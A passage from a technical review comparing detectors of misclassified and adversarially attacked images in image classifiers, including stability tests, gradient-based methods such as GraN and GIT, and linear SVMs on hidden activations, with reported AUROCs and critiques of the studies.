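Kalita and Singh found a similar conflict between fooling the classifier and staying stable. Ordinary PGD, with changes of up to 4 brightness levels, changed 98% of predictions on four CIFAR-10 networks, and their score detected the attacked images with an AUROC of 0.81. When the attack put some weight on stability, it changed 70% of predictions and the AUROC fell to 0.67. With more weight on stability, the AUROC fell to 0.09, but the attack changed only 6% of predictions.

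The AUROC of 0.09 would be very bad for a tampering detector but is much less worrying for an error detector, which should accept most of these images because the attack failed to change their labels. The middle setting is a bigger concern because most of its attacks succeed and the score separates the attacked images poorly from clean ones. Kalita and Singh tried only one form of this attack and do not claim that their score is secure.

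Publishing the detector's design doesn't change its measured miss rate on natural errors, because those errors don't adapt. But its miss rate on attacks rose from 2% to 100% once the attacker knew the design.

A threshold measured on natural errors can still go out of date if the mix of images changes. Kalita and Singh studied networks that classify retinal scans. Drusen, a kind of deposit in the eye, appeared in 8% of the training scans but a quarter of the test scans. One network recognised only 12% of the scans with drusen, and its wrong predictions on them were as stable as its other predictions. The researchers produced a similar effect on CIFAR-10 by removing 98% of the training images of birds and cats. The CIFAR-10 network then recognised these classes only 9% of the time, but the labels it gave them stayed the same under 82% of the mild changes. Operators of a stability detector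 should therefore check how common each class is, as well as the overall miss rate.

### Two conditions that pull an attacker in opposite directions

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, tried to exploit the conflict between fooling the classifier and staying stable. Their detector accepts an image only if it meets both of these conditions:

- **Noise:** adding random noise to the image changes the classifier's probabilities very little.
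- **Boundary:** an attack that the detector itself runs on the image needs only a few steps to change the label.

An ordinary image can meet both conditions: its label survives random noise, and the detector's own attack changes that label in a few steps. This is possible because the changes that lead to another class are small but rare. Random noise rarely produces them, but a search that follows the gradient finds them quickly. If an attacker pushes an image just across the border between two classes, noise can easily push it back, so the image fails the noise condition. If the attacker pushes it further, the label survives noise, but the detector's attack then needs too many steps to change it.

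Yu and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the whole detector and tried to satisfy both conditions. The attacker could mostly satisfy one condition, but at the expense of the other. On ImageNet, with each condition set for a 20% false alarm rate, one version of the attack failed the noise condition 59% of the time and the boundary condition 21% of the time. Another version failed the noise condition 7% of the time and the boundary condition 72% of the time.

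The full detector caught at least 49% of attacks at a 20% false alarm rate and at least 26% at 10%. Feature squeezing caught almost none in the same test. On CIFAR-10, the full detector's minimums fell to 37% and 19%. Yu and colleagues point out that their CIFAR-10 network tolerated much less noise and that its images probably lie further from the class borders, so both assumptions behind the detector are weaker there. The detector also takes about five seconds per clean image, mostly because it runs its own attacks.

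Yu and colleagues didn't test natural errors, but a natural error with a small margin should often fail the noise condition, because noise can easily change its label. It should usually pass the boundary condition, because its label takes only a few steps to change. The boundary condition is more likely to reject an image far from any boundary, where predictions tend to be right.

For natural errors, the boundary condition therefore mostly uses up the false-alarm allowance. Suppose an operator allows a 10% false-alarm rate and gives half to each condition. In the earlier worked example, a score catches 55% of natural errors when given the full 10%, but only 40% when given 5%. The boundary condition would have to catch enough extra attacks to justify that loss. A confident natural error could pass both conditions, just as a confident correct prediction does.

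*Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that attacks each input and rejects those whose labels change after only a few steps. This suits attacks that stop just past the decision boundary. On one CIFAR-10 network, the best version had an AUROC of 0.99 for DeepFool and 0.92 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. It should also catch natural errors close to the boundary, although Zhao and colleagues didn't test this.

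This rule is weaker against more confident attacks because they look more like ordinary images. When Zhao and colleagues raised the Carlini-Wagner confidence setting from 0 to 8 on CIFAR-10, the average number of steps needed to change the label rose from about 1 to 34. The two rules flag opposite sides of the threshold, and natural errors with small margins fit the rule of Zhao and colleagues much better. An operator who also wants to stop informed attackers has a reason to prefer the two-condition detector, but it would miss more natural errors.

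### Which changes to make

The choice of altered copy affects both false alarms and which attacks a detector can catch. In *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) computed the KL score for many image changes on an ImageNet network. They chose each threshold in a way equivalent to maximizing the g-mean, which here balances attacks caught against clean images accepted. The table shows some of their results.

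| Change | Carlini-Wagner caught | FGSM caught | BIM caught | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by 3 pixels | 99% | 67% | 44% | 7% |
| Mirror left to right | 99% | 80% | 41% | 12% |
| Flip upside down | 93% | 77% | 65% | 43% |
| Rotate by 30° | 93% | 83% | 79% | 27% |
| Reduce colour to 4 bits | 100% | 41% | 9% | 33% |
| Replace each pixel with the darkest nearby | 91% | 70% | 90% | 17% |

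Almost any change to the image exposes the Carlini-Wagner attack, because its small perturbations leave the prediction easy to change. BIM pushes the prediction much further into the wrong class, so it often survives a small shift. Heavier changes catch more BIM errors but usually reject more clean images too. With only 120 test images per attack, differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance, but the gap between 99% and 41% for the mirrored copy is far too large for that.

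These results cast doubt on a claim by Bahat and colleagues, who call PGD a much weaker attack than Carlini-Wagner and easy to detect, but give no figures. BIM is closely related to PGD, and it evaded the mirrored-copy check more than half the time. Kalita and Singh measured an AUROC of 0.73 for strong PGD, which also suggests that the near-perfect results for Carlini-Wagner don't extend to every attack.

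The false alarm figures may also be too high. Liu and colleagues chose their clean images at random and counted every alarm on them as false. The ImageNet network of Bahat and colleagues misclassified 19% of such images. If Liu and colleagues' network made mistakes at a similar rate, some of the 12% rejected by the mirrored-copy test were probably natural errors that an error detector should reject.

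Liu and colleagues then trained a small neural network on the scores from nine different changes. Its AUROC was 0.97, compared with 0.90 for the best single change. But they trained it on examples of the same three attacks they used in the test, so it has the same limitation as Introspection-Net. Newer detectors still test stability. *AEGIS* (2026) measures how predictions and hidden features vary under flips, blur, compression and other changes, and *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) covers parts of the image and looks for unstable predictions.

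For natural errors, the best changes depend on the data. Bahat and Shakhnarovich measured how well the softmax confidence on a single altered copy ranked the predictions, from 0 (the worst possible ranking) to 100 (a perfect one). Mirroring the image hardly affected the score on CIFAR-100 but reduced it from 68 to 39 on the house numbers of SVHN, because a mirrored digit is no longer a normal digit. Turning images upside down lowered the score on every dataset they tested. Stronger changes can also worsen detection. When Kalita and Singh strengthened all six of their changes, the AUROC for natural errors fell from 0.903 to 0.755.

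How the detector combines the outputs also matters. Bahat and Shakhnarovich average the probability of the predicted class over all the copies instead of measuring how much the outputs disagree. This outperformed softmax confidence on every dataset. On SVHN, it let the classifier accept 56% of images instead of 17%, with at most 1% errors among accepted predictions. Kalita and Singh also found that averaging helped. On their 14 CIFAR-10 networks, it detected natural errors with an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for softmax confidence.

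Averaging might also suit a shared detector. In the three-class example, the average probability of "cat" is 0.89 for the correct prediction, 0.50 for the natural error and 0.54 for the adversarial one, so a single threshold of 0.7 would catch both errors. Neither study reports how averaging performs against attacks, and an attack that still works after most of the changes would keep its average high.

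## Detectors that read gradients

A detector can compute the same gradient that training uses by treating a new image's predicted class as the right one. If the network is already sure of its prediction, the weights hardly need to change and the gradient is small. The survey *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021) states the hypothesis behind this idea, that wrong predictions conflict more with what the network has learned and so require more re-learning. *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information* (2018) used gradients from all layers to separate right predictions from wrong ones.

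### Why an unsure network has a large gradient

For a predicted class $y$, the usual loss is $-\ln F_y(x)$. Its derivative with respect to each logit is the probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is $y$. Each weight in the last layer multiplies one hidden activation $h_j$, so the weight's gradient is that derivative times $h_j$. Adding up the absolute values over the whole layer gives the L1 norm of its gradient:

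$$\lVert\nabla L\rVert_1 = 2\,\big(1 - F_y(x)\big)\sum_j |h_j|$$

The factor in brackets is the softmax detector's score, and the sum measures the overall size of the activations. Gradients in earlier layers are backpropagated from the same differences between the softmax output and the predicted class, so they also tend to be small when confidence is high.

The plain gradient norm therefore has the same weakness as softmax confidence. In the earlier two-class example, the gap between the logits was 6 for a correct prediction, 1 for a natural error and 12 for a confident attack. If the activations are equally large for all three, the last-layer gradient is about 109 times as large for the natural error as for the correct prediction, but about 400 times smaller for the confident attack than for the correct prediction.

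*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) supports the link between gradient norms and uncertainty. It compares the norms with a much slower estimate of uncertainty, made by sampling many plausible sets of weights and measuring how much their predictions disagree. On three toy problems with four classes each, the correlation between the two was 0.76 to 0.88.

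### How GraN works

Lust and Condurache (2020), in *GraN*, reduce the weakness by blurring the image first. Their detector works in five steps:

1. Classify the image and record the predicted class $y$.
2. Blur the image slightly and run the classifier on the blurred copy $\tilde{x}$.
3. Compute the loss on the copy as if $y$ were the right class, which gives $-\ln F_y(\tilde{x})$.
4. Compute the gradient of this loss for all the weights and take its L1 norm in each layer.
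5. Pass these norms to a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the original prediction is wrong.

Suppose a blur changed the probabilities in the earlier three-class example the same way mirroring did. The table shows the confidence part of the last-layer gradient, $2(1 - F_y)$, with and without the blur.

| Prediction of "cat" | Probability, original | Probability, blurred | Gradient factor, original | Gradient factor, blurred |
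|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Natural error | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Adversarial error | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 1.80 |

The adversarial error has the smallest gradient of the three without the blur, but a threshold of 0.7 catches both errors when the blur is applied. GraN therefore partly tests whether a prediction is stable under blurring, and it can still miss an attack that remains effective after blurring. Lust and Condurache found that blurring improves GraN's results but isn't essential.

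### Results, and the comparison with local intrinsic dimensionality

Lust and Condurache compared GraN with a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which measures how an image's hidden activations are spaced relative to those of 100 training images. If $T_1, \dots, T_k$ are the distances to the $k$ nearest of these, in increasing order, a standard estimate of the dimension, given by Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025), in *GradID*, is

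$$\hat{d} = \left(\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{T_k}{T_j}\right)^{-1}$$

Distances of 1, 2 and 4 give a dimension of about 1, while distances of 3, 3.5 and 4 give 4.7. Earlier researchers had found that this dimension tends to be higher for adversarial inputs than for ordinary ones in the hidden layers.

The table gives the AUROC of both detectors. BIM-a stops as soon as the label changes, while BIM-b continues for a fixed number of steps. The JSMA attack changes the pixels that most influence the prediction. In the noise test, the detector must separate noisy images that the network misclassifies from those it still classifies correctly.

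| Cause of error | MNIST, GraN | MNIST, LID | CIFAR-10, GraN | CIFAR-10, LID | SVHN, GraN | SVHN, LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural error | 0.933 | 0.974 | 0.893 | 0.873 | 0.919 | 0.835 |
| Noise | 0.940 | 0.963 | 0.892 | 0.817 | 0.878 | 0.808 |
| BIM-a | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.847 | 0.822 | 0.919 | 0.873 |
| BIM-b | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| FGSM | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
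| JSMA | 0.958 | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.978 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 0.973 |

GraN does better than LID on natural errors and noise on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but worse in every test on MNIST. For CIFAR-10, GraN stores only the 35 parameters of its regression, while LID has to store 100 images, or about 307,000 numbers. GraN also took 0.5% of LID's computing time, although storing LID's activations in advance would reduce the difference.

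On CIFAR-10, GraN detects natural errors less well than four of the five attacks, but better than BIM-a. On MNIST, it detects them slightly better than Carlini-Wagner errors. Lust and Condurache attribute GraN's weaker results on MNIST to the simplicity of the digits. A network needs only a few features to recognise a digit, so an attack can change those features and leave few others that conflict with the wrong label. The gradient then stays small. On more complex images, other features still point to the right class and make the gradient larger.

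This explanation fits the large drop for Carlini-Wagner, from 0.999 on the other two datasets to 0.920 on MNIST, but it doesn't explain why FGSM and BIM-b remain above 0.99. The ranking of natural errors above Carlini-Wagner on MNIST is also uncertain. At 96.89% accuracy, the network made about 311 errors on the original test set, and only a fifth of them, about 62, went into the detector's test. With that few, the AUROC for natural errors has a standard error of roughly 0.024, about twice the gap between 0.933 for natural errors and 0.920 for Carlini-Wagner.

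GraN isn't clearly better than plain softmax confidence at detecting natural errors on CIFAR-10. Softmax confidence scored 0.92 to 0.93 in the studies described earlier. The comparison is loose because those studies used different networks, and Lust and Condurache didn't test softmax confidence on theirs.

Lust and Condurache also trained a new regression for every cell in the GraN columns, so these results don't show whether one set of weights would work for both kinds of error.

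### Ordinary errors and sensor noise on larger networks

*Efficient detection of adversarial, out-of-distribution and other misclassified samples* (Lust and Condurache, 2021) tested GraN on two deeper networks, a DenseNet and a ResNet, again with separately trained regressions. It compared GraN with the Mahalanobis detector and with a simple baseline that measures how much the blur changes the predicted class's softmax probability. The table gives some of the AUROCs.

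| Network and dataset | Natural errors, GraN | Natural errors, change in softmax | Natural errors, Mahalanobis | Gaussian noise, GraN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.877 | 0.797 | 0.510 | 0.926 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.852 | 0.780 | 0.542 | 0.895 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.870 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.880 |

The researchers tested Gaussian noise, which simulates poor lighting, shot noise, which comes from the random arrival of light, and impulse noise, which simulates bit errors. GraN averaged 0.892 over all the natural-error and noise tests, compared with 0.761 for the baseline and 0.734 for Mahalanobis. It averaged 0.941 on attacks.

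The baseline ignores low confidence, so the gain over it is weaker evidence for gradients than it appears. A misclassified image given a probability of 0.5 both before and after the blur gets the lowest possible score from the baseline. GraN's last-layer gradient would be large for the same image simply because the network is unsure. A fairer test would have included the softmax probability on the blurred or original image.

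The blur helped most against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which make smaller changes than FGSM and BIM. Lust and Condurache suggest that removing a larger perturbation would need a heavier blur, which would also destroy useful detail. GraN's speed advantage is smaller on deep networks because it passes the gradient back through every layer. It took 0.04 seconds per image on the 100-layer DenseNet, twice as long as LID.

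### When an attack makes the gradient smaller

*Gradient Similarity* (Dhaliwal and Shintre, 2018) had already measured, without a blur, how attacks affect the gradient norm. The table shows how often an attacked image had a larger norm than its clean original. CIFAR2 contains two classes from CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR2 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95% | 21% |
| BIM-a | 98% | 93% |
| BIM-b | 64% | 2% |
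| JSMA | 99% | 99% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99% | 88% |
| DeepFool | 99% | 100% |

On CIFAR2, BIM-b almost always makes the gradient smaller. Dhaliwal and Shintre explain that most attacks stop near the border between classes, where small changes to the weights affect the loss strongly, while BIM-b pushes the image further away. They describe BIM-b as the only exception, but in their results FGSM also usually reduces the gradient on CIFAR2. In a test on Android malware, none of the four attacks increased the gradient more than half the time.

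Pixel gradients have a similar link to the distance from the border. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, estimate the smallest change that would alter a label as

$$\frac{\ell_0 - \ell(x)}{\lVert\nabla_x \ell(x)\rVert}$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the loss on the image and $\ell_0$ is the loss at which the label changes. If the loss must rise from 0.1 to 0.7, a gradient of 2 gives a distance of 0.3, and a gradient of 0.2 gives a distance of 3. A detector that flags large gradients therefore tends to flag images near a border, including correctly classified ones, and to accept confident errors far from it.

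Because GraN trains its regressions separately, a reversal like the one for BIM-b might not show in its results. As in the earlier example with a single weight on confidence, one regression could learn to flag small gradients and another to flag large ones, but a shared regression might be unable to do both. I infer this, since Lust and Condurache don't report the weights their regressions learned. The blur may also remove the reversal before the regression receives the norms. Even if it doesn't, the norms from different layers may form a pattern that lets one set of weights flag both.

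Dhaliwal and Shintre used the gradient's direction instead of its norm. They measured the cosine similarity between the new image's gradient and each gradient from a fixed set of training images. The highest cosine was usually lower for attacked images than for clean ones, even under BIM-b. A logistic regression trained on these cosines had an AUROC of at least 0.99 for every attack on the two image datasets.

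When Dhaliwal and Shintre left BIM-b out of the training data, the regression's accuracy on it was 99.5% on CIFAR2 but only 78% on MNIST. For every other attack they left out, accuracy on MNIST was at least 96%. A simpler detector with thresholds on the norm and the highest cosine did little better than chance on CIFAR2 against attackers who knew how it worked, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.59. They didn't test either detector on natural errors.

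### Testing one set of weights

*GIT* (Lust and Condurache, 2023) tested whether one set of weights could work for several kinds of error. Lust and Condurache first trained GraN's regression only on FGSM and applied it to the other kinds of error. Compared with the 2021 regressions, which were trained on natural errors, the AUROC for natural errors fell from 0.877 to 0.792 on DenseNet with CIFAR-10, from 0.852 to 0.818 on DenseNet with CIFAR-100, and from 0.870 to 0.797 on ResNet with CIFAR-100. Each figure is imprecise because the tests contained few natural errors, but the AUROC fell in all three cases.

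Their new detector, GIT, repeats GraN's procedure with several versions of the image. It adds two more noise filters and a copy reconstructed by an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and restore images. Each version has its own regression, and a final regression combines their outputs. With FGSM as the only training attack, GIT raised the AUROC for natural errors on DenseNet with CIFAR-10 from 0.792 to 0.872.

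On the same network, they also changed the training data:

| GIT trained on | Natural errors | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural errors only | 0.877 | 0.527 | 0.469 | 0.170 | 0.667 |
| FGSM only | 0.872 | 0.975 | 0.984 | 0.918 | 0.988 |
| All types | 0.873 | 0.969 | 0.982 | 0.916 | 0.988 |

Weights trained only on natural errors fail on attacks, and for DeepFool they rank most pairs in the wrong order. Weights trained on FGSM, however, do almost as well on natural errors as weights trained on those errors. Training on all types lowers the score on natural errors by only 0.004. These results are the best evidence so far that one set of weights on gradient features can work for both natural errors and attacks, although they come from one network and one dataset.

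The DeepFool result may come from how the researchers built the tests. They adjusted each attack so that about half the attacked images still got the right label, and the detector had to accept those images. This is a good test of an error detector, but it leaves many correct predictions close to a decision boundary. If these predictions have larger gradients than the successful attacks, a regression that has learned to flag large gradients will reject the wrong images.

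The same adjustment means the BIM attack in this test was weak. Dhaliwal and Shintre found the reversal with a BIM attack that continues well past the decision boundary, so GIT's result doesn't show whether one set of weights can catch both the errors caused by that stronger attack and natural errors.

It also does not show that one threshold is enough. Lust and Condurache report the share of errors that GIT, trained on FGSM, catches at a 95% true positive rate. If correct predictions are the positive class, as in their 2021 paper, this corresponds to a 5% false alarm rate. On DenseNet with CIFAR-10, GIT caught 93% of BIM errors and 94% of Carlini-Wagner errors, but only 56% of DeepFool errors and 20% of natural ones. Under the normal distributions in the earlier worked example, GIT's AUROC of 0.872 for natural errors would correspond to catching about 48% of them. On ResNet, GIT caught 54%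 of natural errors. Each test sets its own threshold from its own correct predictions, some of them on attacked images, so an operator with a single threshold would get different rates.

Another test suggests that using the full set of gradients may contribute little. When Lust and Condurache used only the last layer's gradient, GIT's AUROC on DenseNet with CIFAR-10 was 0.873 for natural errors and 0.981 for BIM, compared with 0.872 and 0.984 for all layers. By the formula for the last layer, that gradient's norm depends only on the probability of the original class and the size of the hidden activations. An operator could compute both with a forward pass on each filtered image, without computing gradients. Most of GIT's success on these errors may therefore come from testing whether the prediction holds after the image is filtered.

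### AdvCheck

*AdvCheck* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to a fully shared detector, because it applies one trained detector to both attacks and natural errors. It computes the "local gradient", the derivative of the predicted class's score with respect to the activations in one chosen layer. A small neural network uses all these derivatives to label the input as benign or misclassified.

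Its training set contains only 10 to 15 benign images and 200 to 300 misclassified ones. The misclassified images are benign images with random noise added until the classifier gets them wrong. Training therefore requires no attacks, and replacing the noisy images with FGSM errors made little difference to detection rates.

Chen and colleagues report that AdvCheck detects up to 97% of misclassified natural inputs, compared with an average of about 70% for five other detectors. The rates they report for accepting benign images imply false alarm rates of 0% to 5% on six networks. On the CIFAR-10 network used for the natural-error test, the rate was 0% for AdvCheck and 27% for LID, so AdvCheck doesn't achieve its high detection rate by rejecting many benign images.

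The natural-error test is much weaker than the headline suggests. It used one network and two groups of 500 images. The first group contained training images that the network misclassified. These may be unusual, since a network generally fits its training data well. The network's validation accuracy was 91.04%, so it made about 900 ordinary errors on 10,000 images it hadn't trained on, and these would have made a better test.

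For the second group, the researchers imitated weather conditions with DeepXplore, a tool that uses a network's internals to test it. If the tool selected changes because they fooled this classifier, the resulting errors are closer to adversarial errors than natural ones.

The published definition of the local gradient is also hard to reconcile with some of AdvCheck's results. Chen and colleagues define the class score as its value before the softmax. In the standard versions of two of their networks, ResNet20 and MobileNetV1, only one linear layer separates the chosen layer from these scores. The derivative is then the linear layer's weights for the predicted class, which are the same for every image with that prediction, so it can't distinguish a right prediction from a wrong one. Yet AdvCheck reports detection rates of 93% to 100% for attacks on these networks. The calculation may have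 differed from the definition, for example by using softmax probabilities, so another group should reproduce the results before an operator relies on them.

Chen and colleagues also tested attacks designed to keep the local gradient close to that of a benign image. AdvCheck still detected between 82% and 96% of them. On ImageNet, its detection rate fell from 94% to 82% as the attack's weight on matching the gradient increased, and the researchers didn't test higher weights.

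### A detector that needs the true label

GradID, a 2025 detector, collects last-layer gradients from clean images and measures how much adding a new image's gradient changes their estimated intrinsic dimension. Razmjoo and colleagues report that it caught between 92.7% and 100% of attacks on CIFAR-10, depending on the type of attack.

GradID computes the gradient using the true label. An operator who knew the true label could find every error by comparing it with the prediction, without a detector. Using the true label also makes successful attacks much easier to detect, because they give the true class a low probability, which produces a large gradient. GraN uses the predicted label, which is always available.

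GradID flags images whose values fall outside the 10th to 90th percentile range for clean images, so its reported detection rates come with a false alarm rate of about 20%. Razmjoo and colleagues didn't measure detection of natural errors, and they acknowledge that they focused on attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector.

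## Detectors that read hidden activations

A gradient norm compresses a whole layer into one number. A detector that reads the layer's activations directly may get thousands of numbers per image. In work first posted in 2020 and published in 2022, Gorbett and Blanchard used a very simple detector of this kind. They are among the few researchers who have trained a single model on natural and adversarial errors together.

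### A linear detector with 2,058 inputs

Their detector is the linear support vector machine (SVM) introduced earlier. It reads the activations $h(x)$ in the last hidden layer and the softmax probabilities sorted by size, so each position always holds the same rank, such as the highest probability or the runner-up, whichever class it belongs to. For CIFAR-10 there are 2,048 activations and 10 probabilities. The SVM multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

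$$s(x) = w \cdot h(x) + v \cdot \text{sort}(F(x)) + b$$

The inputs that score exactly at the threshold form a flat boundary, like a line in two dimensions or a plane in three.

Gorbett and Blanchard collected four types of error: natural errors, successful attacks, images corrupted by effects such as noise or blur, and images of things the network never learned to classify. They attacked only images the network had classified correctly, and they included an attacked or corrupted image only if the network got it wrong. The SVM therefore learns to separate right predictions from wrong ones, as an error detector should. Each test used equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. The tests used five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data, tests on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every fifth has been tested.

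### How one flat boundary can catch different errors

A flat boundary can catch errors that don't resemble each other, as long as they all fall on the same side of it. Suppose a detector uses two features. The first is doubt, meaning how much less confident the network is than on a typical correct prediction. The second is the activity of some hidden feature.

| Input | Doubt | Hidden feature | Doubt + hidden | Doubt + 6 × hidden |
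|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural error | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| FGSM error | 0 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| PGD error | −3 | 1 | −2 | 3 |

The natural error and the FGSM error are farther from each other than either is from the correct prediction. But both have a sum of 3, so a threshold of 1.5 on the sum detects both.

The CIFAR-10 errors seem to follow this pattern. Gorbett and Blanchard trained additional SVMs to distinguish types of error. These separated natural errors from FGSM errors with an AUROC of 1.0, and the hardest pair, corrupted and unfamiliar images, with 0.935. Softmax confidence reached only 0.52 to 0.68 on the same pairs. The error types are therefore quite distinct in the hidden layer, yet one boundary can separate most of them from correct predictions.

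Gorbett and Blanchard attribute the SVM's success to the "blessing of dimensionality", the finding that a flat boundary can usually separate two sets of points if each point has enough coordinates. But separating the training images is weak evidence that the SVM can detect errors. The CIFAR-10 network made 475 natural errors, so a balanced dataset has 950 images, 760 of them for training. With 2,058 features, a flat boundary can almost always separate 760 points perfectly, even if their labels are random. Only the results on held-out images show that the SVM has learned something about errors.

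### Results by type of error

The next table gives AUROCs. For each type of error, the researchers trained a separate SVM on that type alone. Only the last row is for the jointly trained SVM, whose pool also includes corrupted and unfamiliar images. One version of the Carlini-Wagner attack limits the total change to the image, and the other limits the largest change to any pixel.

| Type of error | CIFAR-10, softmax | CIFAR-10, SVM | Tiny ImageNet, softmax | Tiny ImageNet, SVM |
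|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.930 | 0.939 | 0.860 | 0.847 |
| FGSM | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Carlini-Wagner, total change | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.908 | 0.967 |
| Carlini-Wagner, largest change | 0.916 | 1.000 | 0.855 | 0.887 |
| PGD | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| Pooled errors | 0.925 | 0.969 | 0.886 | 0.931 |

The SVM improves on softmax confidence much more for attacks than for natural errors. Its gain of 0.009 on natural errors in CIFAR-10 is small given that the test included only 475 such errors, and on Tiny ImageNet it does worse than softmax confidence. The paper's abstract gives higher joint figures for these datasets, 0.973 and 0.957, but they come from networks trained with outlier exposure, which uses extra images from outside the classes.

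The first version of the paper, *Utilizing Network Properties to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, tests the two parts of the detector's input separately, which helps explain the difference. For natural errors on CIFAR-10, the sorted probabilities alone gave an AUROC of 0.925 and the hidden activations alone gave 0.750. For the Carlini-Wagner attack that limits the largest change, the probabilities gave 0.780 and the activations gave 1.00. That version trained and tested each SVM on the same images, which tends to inflate the score of a detector with many features, yet the activations still did badly on natural errors.

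Whether hidden activations or sorted probabilities work better for a given kind of error depends on the network. On Tiny ImageNet, the activations alone scored only 0.570 and 0.600 on the two Carlini-Wagner attacks, while the sorted probabilities scored 0.982 and 0.920. On ImageNet, the activations did better than the probabilities even on natural errors, with 0.908 against 0.862.

For ImageNet, Gorbett and Blanchard also report the false alarm rate at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of errors.

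| Type of error, ImageNet | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, SVM | False alarms, softmax | False alarms, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.853 | 0.898 | 50.6% | 39.5% |
| FGSM | 0.949 | 1.000 | 22.2% | 0% |
| Carlini-Wagner, total change | 0.890 | 0.930 | 22.3% | 23.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner, largest change | 0.870 | 0.875 | 32.0% | 44.4% |
| PGD | 0.990 | 0.996 | 3.0% | 0.1% |
| Pooled errors | 0.881 | 0.941 | 47.2% | 27.7% |

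The SVM's AUROCs in this table come from the column headed AUPR (area under the precision-recall curve) in the published version, on the assumption that its AUPR and AUROC headings are swapped. The published version lists the pooled AUPR as 0.941 and the pooled AUROC as 0.947, but Gorbett and Blanchard's abstract gives the ImageNet AUROC as 0.941. If the headings are correct, the SVM's AUROC is 0.868 for natural errors and 0.847 for the second Carlini-Wagner attack, where softmax confidence has a higher AUROC.

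The false alarm rates don't depend on that correction. To catch 95% of natural errors, the SVM has to reject about two in five correct predictions, which is fewer than softmax confidence rejects but still too many for most uses. On both Carlini-Wagner attacks, the SVM raises more false alarms than softmax confidence, although the paper says the SVM easily outperformed softmax across all its tests.

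### Errors or altered images?

The SVMs may score highly on attacks because they recognise altered images. In these tests, every correct prediction is on an unaltered photograph and every adversarial error is on an altered one, so an SVM could do very well without learning anything about errors. The perfect separation of natural errors from FGSM errors fits this explanation, since both groups consist entirely of wrong predictions.

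To check this for corrupted images, Gorbett and Blanchard trained an SVM to separate those that the CIFAR-10 network got wrong from those it got right, and its AUROC was 0.956. Since both groups had been altered, the hidden layer must carry some information about the errors themselves. But this was a newly trained SVM, so the joint one might still reject corrupted images that the network gets right. They didn't run the same check with failed attacks.

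### What the joint figure hides

The joint SVM reaches an AUROC of 0.969 on CIFAR-10, close to the results of the separate SVMs. Gorbett and Blanchard present this as evidence that one linear model can detect every type of error, but there are two reasons to doubt it.

The pool seems to leave out PGD errors. The networks' average confidence on these errors was nearly 100%, higher than on correct predictions. Softmax confidence can only get an AUROC of 0.999 on them if the researchers reversed its direction for that row, so that high confidence counted as suspect. In a pool, the score has to use the same direction for every error, and its AUROC is the average of its AUROCs on the individual sets of errors, weighted by each set's share of the pool. Softmax confidence averages 0.926 over the eight CIFAR-10 sets other than PGD, almost exactly the pooled figure of 0.925. With PGD included as a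 ninth set and scored in the usual direction, the average would be about 0.82.

A pooled figure can also hide a loss on natural errors. The separate SVMs have an average AUROC of 0.981 over the same eight sets, so joint training lowered the average by about 0.012 if the sets had equal shares of the pooled data. If that loss came entirely from natural errors, their AUROC would have dropped from 0.939 to 0.84.

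Another experiment suggests that natural errors did account for much of the loss. Gorbett and Blanchard trained SVMs on three of four CIFAR-10 sets (natural errors, FGSM errors, corrupted images and house numbers) and tested each on the set they had left out. The SVM that hadn't trained on natural errors detected them with an AUROC of 0.863, which the researchers describe as similar to the original rate. If they mean the rate for an SVM trained on all four sets, joint training had already lowered the AUROC for natural errors most of the way from the specialised SVM's 0.939 to 0.863. If they mean the specialised SVM's rate, the two figures aren't very similar.

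### Why PGD needs its own model

Gorbett and Blanchard found that joint detection failed on PGD, and they say PGD errors "will need their own model". They attribute the failure to the classifier's confidence. Its average confidence in correct predictions was 80% on ImageNet and 86% on Tiny ImageNet, while the averages for the sets of errors other than PGD ranged from 25% to 93%. A joint SVM therefore learns to treat low confidence as a sign of error, which makes high-confidence PGD errors look correct.

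The toy example shows why the hidden activations may not make up for this. The PGD error has a doubt of −3, so its sum is −2, well below the threshold. Multiplying the hidden feature by 6 raises the score to 3, and the detector catches the error. But the larger weight also magnifies ordinary variation. If the hidden feature is 0.5 higher than usual on a correct prediction, the score rises from 0 to 3 and the detector raises a false alarm. A detector for PGD alone avoids this problem because it can subtract doubt instead of adding it. The PGD error then scores 4, the correct prediction 0 and the natural error −3.

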